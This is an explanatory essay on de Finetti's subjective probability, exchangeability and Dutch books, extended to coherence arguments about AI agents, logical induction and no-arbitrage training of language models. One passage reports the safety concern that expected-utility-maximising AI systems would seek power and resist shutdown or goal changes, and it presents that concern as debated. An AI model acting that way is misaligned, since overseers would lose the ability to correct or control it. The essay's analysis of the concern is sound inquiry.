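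Beta distributions show how two people with different opinions converge. Suppose one person has a uniform Φ and another has Beta(10,10), which weights each rate in proportion to ξ⁹(1−ξ)⁹ and so favours rates near one half. After r successes in n trials, the second person's forecast is (r+10)/(n+20). After 70 successes in 100, the first person forecasts 71/102, or 0.696, and the second forecasts 80/120, or 0.667. After 7,000 in 10,000, both forecast about 0.700. De Finetti could explain in this way why people who have seen the same long record, such as insurers, tend to agree.

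However, they need not agree. A person whose Φ gives no weight to rates above 0.6 will never forecast more than 0.6, even after a million heads in a row, but is still as coherent as the other two.

### Short sequences and orderly ones

The theorem requires a sequence that could continue forever. Suppose an urn contains one red and one black ball, and someone draws both without replacement. Red-black and black-red each have probability 1/2, so the draws are exchangeable. But two reds are impossible, so ∫ ξ² dΦ(ξ) would have to be 0. That would put all the weight on ξ = 0, and red could not come first either, so no Φ fits. *Quantum de Finetti theorems for states and channels in any distance measure* (2026) attributes this counterexample to the American statistician Persi Diaconis. The two draws can't be extended to an exchangeable sequence of three, because at least two of the three would have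 to match in colour, while exchangeability would require every pair to differ.

The formula is approximately right for long finite sequences. In *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980), Diaconis and David Freedman proved that if k events belong to an exchangeable sequence of n, some mixture of independent trials comes close to the person's probabilities for them. When each event can only succeed or fail, the error is at most 4k/n. For ten tosses out of 10,000, no probability is off by more than 0.004. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) treats the infinite sequence as a useful fiction, like other limits that statisticians use to approximate large samples. This seems fair for coins and insurance, but for the urn with two balls the bound is 4, which is uninformative because no probability can be off by more than 1.

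Even in an unlimited sequence, exchangeability prevents a forecaster from learning from the order of outcomes. Suppose a coin lands heads, tails, heads, tails, and keeps alternating for 100 tosses. A forecaster with a uniform Φ sees 50 heads in 100 and gives heads on the next toss a probability of 51/102, exactly one half. A million alternating tosses would lead to the same forecast, because the forecaster had already decided that order was irrelevant.

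To notice the pattern, the forecaster must have allowed for it from the start. Suppose the forecaster had given probability 0.01 to strict alternation beginning with heads and divided the other 0.99 as before. The uniform opinion gives any particular order of five heads and five tails a probability of 1/2,772, so after ten alternating tosses the probability of strict alternation is already about 0.97. A more systematic approach is to let the probability of a series depend only on its first result and on how often heads and tails each follow heads and each follow tails. Diaconis and Freedman proved a representation theorem for this weaker symmetry too, and Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) present it alongside the original in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* A forecaster who takes this approach and applies Laplace's rule separately to what follows heads and what follows tails will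 give heads a probability of 50/51 after the 100 tosses, the last of which was tails. But this forecaster too has chosen in advance which patterns to look for.

### Hume's problem and objective chance

The philosopher David Hume argued that no reasoning can take us from past cases to future ones without already assuming that the future will resemble the past. De Finetti says that he has explained induction but not proved it, so he doesn't claim to have refuted Hume. When people expect a frequency to continue, their expectation follows from opinions they held before the first observation, and coherence doesn't require anyone to hold those opinions.

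A coherent person can also come to think heads less likely after seeing many heads. Someone might be certain that exactly 500 of a coin's next 1,000 tosses will land heads, with every order equally probable. After 70 heads in 100 tosses, 430 heads remain for the other 900, so the person's probability of heads on the next toss falls from 0.5 to 0.478. This is a version of the gambler's fallacy, but the person's opinions are coherent and even exchangeable. De Finetti could say only that he didn't share them. His theory is quite persuasive as an account of how people learn, but it doesn't explain why they are right to learn that way.

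Critics, including Gillies, doubt that anyone would ignore the order of the tosses, in a sequence of any length, unless they already believed that the same physical set-up was producing each toss with the same objective chance. If that belief is the reason for judging the tosses exchangeable, de Finetti's account still tacitly relies on objective chance.

A person can have other reasons for the judgement, though. The draws from a well-shuffled pack are exchangeable, although they are not independent trials with a fixed chance. Someone may also treat the digits from a computer program as exchangeable while knowing that the program fixes every digit in advance, because they can't tell the positions apart. So the judgement does not logically require a belief in chance. The critics have a stronger argument about how much the judgement commits a person to. Ignoring every possible pattern for ever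 is a drastic commitment, and for a coin it is hard to think of a better reason for it than the belief that the coin and the manner of tossing stay the same. De Finetti can accept a belief about the coin's shape as a reason, since a shape is an observable fact. The theorem cannot settle whether the person must also believe that the shape produces a chance, because people with and without that belief make the same bets.

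### Changing one's mind

On de Finetti's account, a person who moves from 0.5 to 0.696 after 70 heads in 100 tosses held both P(heads) = 0.5 and P(heads given 70 in 100) = 0.696 from the beginning. The person now uses the second because its condition has come true, and has not corrected the earlier opinion. In his terms, learning changes the argument of P (what stands inside the brackets) but not P itself. He illustrates this with a lottery in which ticket number 2374 is as improbable as any other before the draw. Someone who learns that it has won becomes certain of it, but the result does not show that the person was wrong to think it so improbable beforehand.

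This describes a person who sticks to the plan, but the product rule does not require that. A person could quote 0.696 for the conditional bet today, quote 0.4 after seeing 70 heads in 100 tosses, and still have coherent prices on each occasion.

The American philosopher David Lewis devised a further argument for keeping to the plan, which Paul Teller published in 1973. It is a diachronic Dutch book, one that uses bets made at different times. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person gives T probability 0.2 and gives S probability 0.5 if T is true, but will move to 0.6 for S on learning T. An opponent who knows this makes two bets at once. The person pays 0.02 for a ticket worth 0.10 if T is true, and sells the opponent a ticket worth 1 if S is true for 0.50, with this sale cancelled if T is false. If T is false, the person loses 0.02. If T is true, the person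 gains 0.08 on the first ticket but then buys back the ticket on S for 0.60, losing 0.10. The net loss is again 0.02, whether or not S is true.

Unlike in the earlier arguments, the opponent must know in advance how the person will respond to T, and so can't exploit someone who follows no fixed rule and whose changes of mind nobody can foresee. Christensen also pointed out that an opponent can make a certain profit from two people who disagree about S by buying from one and selling to the other, yet we don't conclude that either is irrational. A defender of the argument must therefore explain why a person should agree with their own later opinions more closely than with a neighbour's. The argument does show that it is self-defeating to announce one rule for conditional bets while planning to follow another. It gives much less reason to condemn someone who sincerely made a plan and later changed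 their mind.

### Predictions from examples in a prompt

Researchers have recently asked whether de Finetti's theorem applies to transformers, the neural networks behind language models, when they predict from examples in a prompt. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) assumes that the examples are exchangeable and uses the theorem to treat such predictions as forecasts of de Finetti's kind. But the theorem describes a model's predictions only if those predictions are themselves exchangeable, and Mittal, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling*, prove that designing a transformer to ignore the order of its examples does not guarantee this. In their counterexample, a model gives 1 a probability of 2/3 on each of the first two draws, and on the third it gives 0 a probability equal to the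 average of the first two results. The order of earlier results never affects a prediction. Yet after a first result of 1, the probability of 0 is 1/3 for the second draw and 5/6 for the third, and exchangeability requires these to be equal. Falck and colleagues found violations of this requirement in language models on several synthetic tasks in 2024, as *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) reports. Aswadi, Ma and Wei had more success with a small transformer trained on success-or-failure sequences with a uniform mixing distribution. They showed it 5 successes in 32 trials and had it generate many long continuations. The success rates in the completed sequences closely matched Beta(6,28), the mixing distribution that a coherent forecaster would then have. Aswadi and colleagues caution that researchers must separately establish that a trained model's predictions are exchangeable, that tests on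 a larger transformer for tabular data have been inconclusive, and that nobody knows whether the method carries over to language models.

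## How did coherence enter theories of AI agents?

De Finetti's argument constrains what people believe but not what they want. Two people can agree that rain has probability 0.6 and still disagree about whether to carry an umbrella. A theory of how an agent will act therefore has to cover preferences too, and the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern supplied the standard one in 1944. They considered an agent choosing between lotteries, which yield various outcomes with known probabilities. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent chooses as if it were maximising expected utility exactly when its preferences satisfy four axioms:

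1. Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
3. Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a given chance of X to the same chance of Y, when it would otherwise get the same thing in both cases.
4. Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and some other mixture is worse.

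The utilities come from comparisons much like those de Finetti made with lottery tickets. The best outcome is assigned a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. If an agent is indifferent between a holiday in Rome and a gamble with a 0.7 chance of the best outcome and a 0.3 chance of the worst, the holiday has a utility of 0.7. In 1954 Savage dropped the assumption that the probabilities are known and derived both probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences.

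### From avoiding losses to maximising utility

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used ideas of this kind to argue about AI systems that did not yet exist. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) starts with a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The diner is about to get a mushroom slice and pays a penny to switch to pineapple. The diner then accepts a free swap to onion and another back to mushroom, ending up with the original slice and one penny less. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy because refusing every swap would have been better in at least one respect and no worse in any other.

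His next example is a hospital administrator who cares only about saving as many lives as possible. The administrator pays 1,000,000 dollars for a liver transplant that saves one life, but refuses to pay 100,000 for a dialysis machine that would save three. Reversing the two decisions would save two more lives and leave 900,000 dollars to spend. If no such improvement is possible, the administrator must be acting as if a life had a consistent price in dollars, apart from complications with very large purchases. Yudkowsky extends the reasoning to uncertain outcomes and concludes that an agent which never pursues dominated strategies will look as if it has probabilities and utilities. He grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but he expects that a much more intelligent machine would still look coherent to people because they could not spot its remaining mistakes.

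This matters for AI safety because many researchers expect an agent that maximises expected utility to seek power and resources, and to resist attempts to shut it down or change its goals. If any capable system became such an agent merely by avoiding foolish losses, developers could do little to prevent it.

One reply is that the conclusion is empty. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* reports the AI researcher Rohin Shah's point that any history of behaviour maximises some utility function, namely one that ranks that exact history above all others. A robot that only twitches could be maximising the utility of twitching. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline has not exploited this traveller, who wanted the trip,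 and the diner might likewise have enjoyed the swaps.

Shah's point shows that the argument needs an assumption about what the agent cares about. In his examples, Yudkowsky assumes that the administrator cares only about lives and the diner only about pizza and pennies. With such an assumption, coherence does rule out some behaviour. Grace accepts that any behaviour is consistent with maximising some utility function, but thinks coherence arguments give some reason to expect goal-directed behaviour. This seems right for a system that already has fairly simple preferences about outcomes, because it would get more of what it wants by removing conflicts between them. But coherence arguments give no reason to expect a system to have such preferences in the first place.

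### Preferences with gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley makes a different objection in *There are no coherence theorems*. The *Coherence theorems* entry on Arbital, the reference site for which Yudkowsky wrote his essay, describes such theorems as showing, broadly, that an agent without a consistent preference ordering must be pursuing dominated strategies. Thornley argues that no theorem shows this. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage connect axioms with expected utility, but neither involves losses. The Dutch book theorem is about losses but constrains only probabilities. The complete class theorem, which statisticians use to compare decision rules, connects expected utility with avoiding dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

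Philosophers have tried to fill this gap with money pumps, series of trades like the diner's that exploit anyone who breaks a given axiom. Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book presents money pumps for all four axioms. His arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness, so Thornley concentrates on that axiom.

Completeness rules out what Thornley calls preferential gaps, in which a person has no preference between two options and slightly improving one of them doesn't create a preference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will choose whichever one gains a dollar. But someone who cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar, so this person is not indifferent.

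Such a person seems open to exploitation. They might swap the egg for the album and then the album for the egg minus a dollar, losing a dollar overall, since they don't strictly prefer what they give up in either trade. But their preferences don't require them to make both trades. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option one has already turned down. Under this policy, a person who has given up the egg will not accept the egg minus a dollar. Thornley proves that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can predict its own later choices.

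An agent with this policy might refuse to exchange the egg for the album and a dollar if it owned the egg, and refuse to exchange the album for the egg and a dollar if it owned the album. No utility function over its possessions that values dollars can explain both refusals, yet neither refusal leaves the agent with something worse in every respect than what it could have had. Thornley therefore seems right that an agent can avoid losses without having complete preferences. An AI system might still end up with complete preferences for another reason, such as how its developers train it.

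De Finetti similarly assumes that bettors have no preferential gaps, since he requires them to set a single price for each bet, at which they would either buy or sell it. In Cedric Smith's scheme, a bettor can set two prices, a lower one for buying and a higher one for selling. Between those prices the bettor has a preferential gap, meaning that they have no preference between trading and declining, and a slightly better price need not give them one.

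### The 87,653rd digit of π

Even an agent with complete preferences would struggle to be coherent in de Finetti's sense, because his definition assumes that the agent knows every logical relation between events. For example, someone who has not calculated the 87,653rd decimal digit of π would reasonably give a probability of 0.1 to the statement that it is a 7. But if the digit is a 7, the statement follows logically from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2, and a coherent person must be at least as sure of a consequence as of what it follows from. The only coherent probability is therefore 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false.

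A bookie who has calculated the digit can always profit. If it is a 7, the bookie buys a ticket for 0.1 and gains 0.9. If not, the bookie sells the ticket and gains 0.1. An opponent who already knows whether it rained can also win every time, but that is not a Dutch book, because the weather could have been different. The digit is mathematically fixed, so the person's loss was logically certain before anyone placed a bet. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, credit the philosopher Ellery Eells with the point that one unknown theorem is enough for a Dutch book. Coherence therefore requires logical omniscience, knowing every logical consequence of one's beliefs.

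The British statistician I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed requiring people to respect only the implications they have already proved. This is more realistic, but it leaves open what probability someone should give an unproved statement, even though they may have plenty of evidence about it.

### Traders who learn from proofs

The same team had answered that question a year earlier in *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016). The five researchers, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation in Berkeley, imagine a reasoner who runs a market in mathematical statements. Each day, the reasoner sets a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence in a formal language. A share in a sentence is worth 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false, so the prices serve as probabilities.

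Meanwhile, a slow deductive process proves theorems. By day n, it might have listed every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner can see this list and tries to predict what will appear on it later.

The reasoner's opponents are traders, which are computable strategies that specify how many shares to buy or sell each day at whatever prices the reasoner names. A trader must be efficient, meaning that the time needed to compute its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in a price cannot make it jump from buying to selling.

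Garrabrant and colleagues calculate what a trader's cash and shares would be worth under every assignment of true or false to sentences that is consistent with the theorems proved so far. The trader exploits the market if these possible values, taken over all days, have a lower limit but no upper limit. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no efficiently computable trader exploits.

Suppose the reasoner prices 1 + 1 = 2 at 0.5 every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If a proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most 5. Every share is now certain to be worth 1, so the trader's guaranteed wealth rises by 0.5 a day forever. The reasoner is therefore not a logical inductor.

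This condition is weaker than de Finetti's in three respects. First, it protects the reasoner only against efficient traders, whereas de Finetti's bookie may know anything that logic implies. Second, it allows individual sure losses, as long as they do not add up to an unlimited profit for the trader. For example, a trader who happens to know the 87,653rd digit of π can win only a limited amount if the reasoner corrects the price once the proof appears. Third, a combination of bets counts as a sure gain only when the theorems proved so far guarantee it.

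### Finding prices that nobody can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by describing an algorithm that produces one. The algorithm lists all efficient traders and brings one more into the market each day. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of 1, 2, 3 and so on, and scales down any trade that could lose more than the copy's budget. It then pools the copies into one trader, giving the copy of trader k with budget b a weight of 1/2^(k+b). These weights shrink fast enough that the pool can never lose more than 2. Every copy still has a fixed share of the pool, so if any efficient trader could exploit the market, the pool could too.

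The algorithm then has to find prices at which the pool cannot make money. Suppose it takes a set of prices, raises the price of every sentence the pool would buy and lowers the price of every sentence it would sell, keeping all prices between 0 and 1. Because the pool's orders change continuously with the prices, L. E. J. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the pool either doesn't trade in a sentence, buys it at 1 or sells it at 0, and none of these can earn a profit. For a pool that buys 0.6 − p shares of a single sentence at price p, the fixed point is 0.6.

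In practice the algorithm searches for an approximation that limits the pool's gain on day n to 1/2ⁿ. The total gain over all days is then less than 1, so neither the pool nor any trader in it can exploit the market. Unlike de Finetti's bettor, the algorithm can compute how its opponents will respond to any prices before it sets them.

Continuity also deals with the paradox of a sentence stating that its own price today is below 0.5. If the price is below 0.5, the sentence is true and traders should buy it; otherwise it is false and they should sell. If traders switched abruptly from buying to selling at 0.5, the reasoner would have no stable price. With continuous traders, the prices of a sequence of such sentences, one for each day, converge to 0.5.

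### Coherence in the limit

The price of any sentence in a logical inductor eventually converges. If the price of some sentence instead kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6, a trader could repeatedly buy one share below 0.4 and sell it above 0.6, gaining at least 0.2 each time. Since the trader never owns more than one share, the possible loss would stay small while the profit grew without limit. This contradicts the definition of a logical inductor, so the price must converge. To satisfy the continuity condition, the trader has to buy gradually as the price falls from 0.45 to 0.4 and sell gradually as it rises from 0.55 to 0.6. This reduces the guaranteed gain to 0.1 per cycle, but the profit still grows without limit.

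The limiting prices are coherent. They are 1 for every theorem and 0 for every sentence that the axioms refute, and if A and B are incompatible, the price of "A or B" is the sum of the prices of A and B, as de Finetti required. The proof uses his Dutch book, repeated daily. If the price of "A or B" stayed 0.01 above that sum, a trader could wait for a proof that A and B are incompatible, then sell "A or B" and buy A and B separately each day, gaining about 0.01 each time.

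Coherence in the limit is a modest achievement on its own, since a reasoner could give theorems absurd probabilities until they were proved. Garrabrant and colleagues consider it more important that a logical inductor can learn patterns before the proofs are found. For example, a program might always output 0, 1 or 2 but take longer and longer to run. It is easy to write down the statement that its nth output is one of these numbers, but proving it may take far more than n days. A logical inductor's price for the nth statement on day n still approaches 1. If it did not, a trader could profit by repeatedly buying these statements cheaply and waiting for the proofs.

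When no efficient trader can find a pattern, the prices approach the observed frequency. For example, the market could price, on day n, the claim that the digit of π in position 10ⁿ is a 7. Known methods soon can't calculate that digit in the time available. If a tenth of these digits are 7s and no efficient strategy can predict which, the price approaches 0.1. So the person who gave probability 0.1 to a claim about a distant digit, and was incoherent by de Finetti's definition, was reasoning much as a logical inductor would.

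These guarantees concern the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that they imply little about any particular day. They prove that we cannot compute how long a logical inductor will take to become nearly certain of a given theorem. If we could, we could wait that long and check the price. A price that was still too low would show that the sentence had no proof, and no computer program can determine whether a proof exists for every sentence. The criterion also permits any prices during the first million days, because finitely many mistakes cannot give a trader unlimited profit.

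The algorithm is also extremely inefficient because it searches through possible prices by brute force. It can't focus on the questions that matter to a decision, and it doesn't choose actions. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, an ideal method that no computer can carry out but that resembles many practical ones. Logical induction shows that a reasoner can approach coherence without being logically omniscient. Thornley's objection concerns preferences, so logical induction doesn't answer it.

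### Training language models against traders

In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) turned the idea of a limited trader into a method for training language models. The traders can combine only a few related statements at a time, because checking a large set for full coherence is NP-complete and nobody has a generally efficient method for such problems. The simplest trader bets on a statement and its negation. If a model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, the trader sells bets on both for 1.2, pays out 1 and keeps 0.2, or 0.1 per unit staked. Another trader compares a model's answers to the same question in two formats, such as yes-or-no in Russian and true-or-false in English.

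Dragonevskiy also gives a reason to expect contradictions between formats. Suppose half of a model's training text comes from an author who asserts a claim and half from one who denies it. Each author writes in their own style 80 per cent of the time and in the other's 20 per cent. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.8 in the first style and 0.2 in the second. A trader who buys at 0.2 and sells at 0.8 gains 0.6 whether or not the claim is true. The model correctly predicts what the authors would write, but a user's choice of style is no evidence about the claim. More text from the same two authors would not remove the contradiction.

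The main training experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Dragonevskiy penalised the model by the most a trader could win from it with two bets, while also training it to answer factual questions. In a first attempt, two of the four runs became coherent but lost accuracy, falling to chance on questions that required a chain of comparisons. A model can avoid losing to any trader by giving everything a probability of 0.5, or by being certain of a consistent set of falsehoods.

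Dragonevskiy then added a Brier penalty on statements of known truth and repeated the training ten times. The typical guaranteed profit from negations was 0.0015, against 0.282 for models trained only on the factual questions, and the average profit from comparing formats was 0.041, against 0.116. Accuracy on new factual questions was 85 per cent, against 83 per cent without the traders. The Brier penalty alone reduced the profit from negations to 0.118 but did not improve consistency between formats, so that improvement came from the traders. Similar training of Phi-3.5-mini, from another model family, halved the profit from comparing formats. The test questions came from the same kinds of template as the training questions, so the experiments do not show that the models would be more consistent in ordinary conversation.

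The results were harder to interpret at 7 billion parameters. Before any of this training, Qwen2.5-7B already seemed almost perfectly coherent when asked in a single format, with a median guaranteed profit of 0.0001. But it also gave probabilities close to 0 or 1 for most of its answers, and a model that does this passes many of the tests automatically. For instance, if it gives 0 to two statements and to their conjunction, no trader can guarantee a profit by betting on the three, even if both statements are true. It also had large contradictions on particular subjects, such as the heights of mountains and the lengths of rivers, which the median didn't reflect. Dragonevskiy concludes that some of the apparent improvement in coherence with size was an increase in confidence. SmolLM3-3B, from a different developer, was much more confident about real subjects than about invented ones, so the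 problem may come from how developers train particular models and not from size alone.
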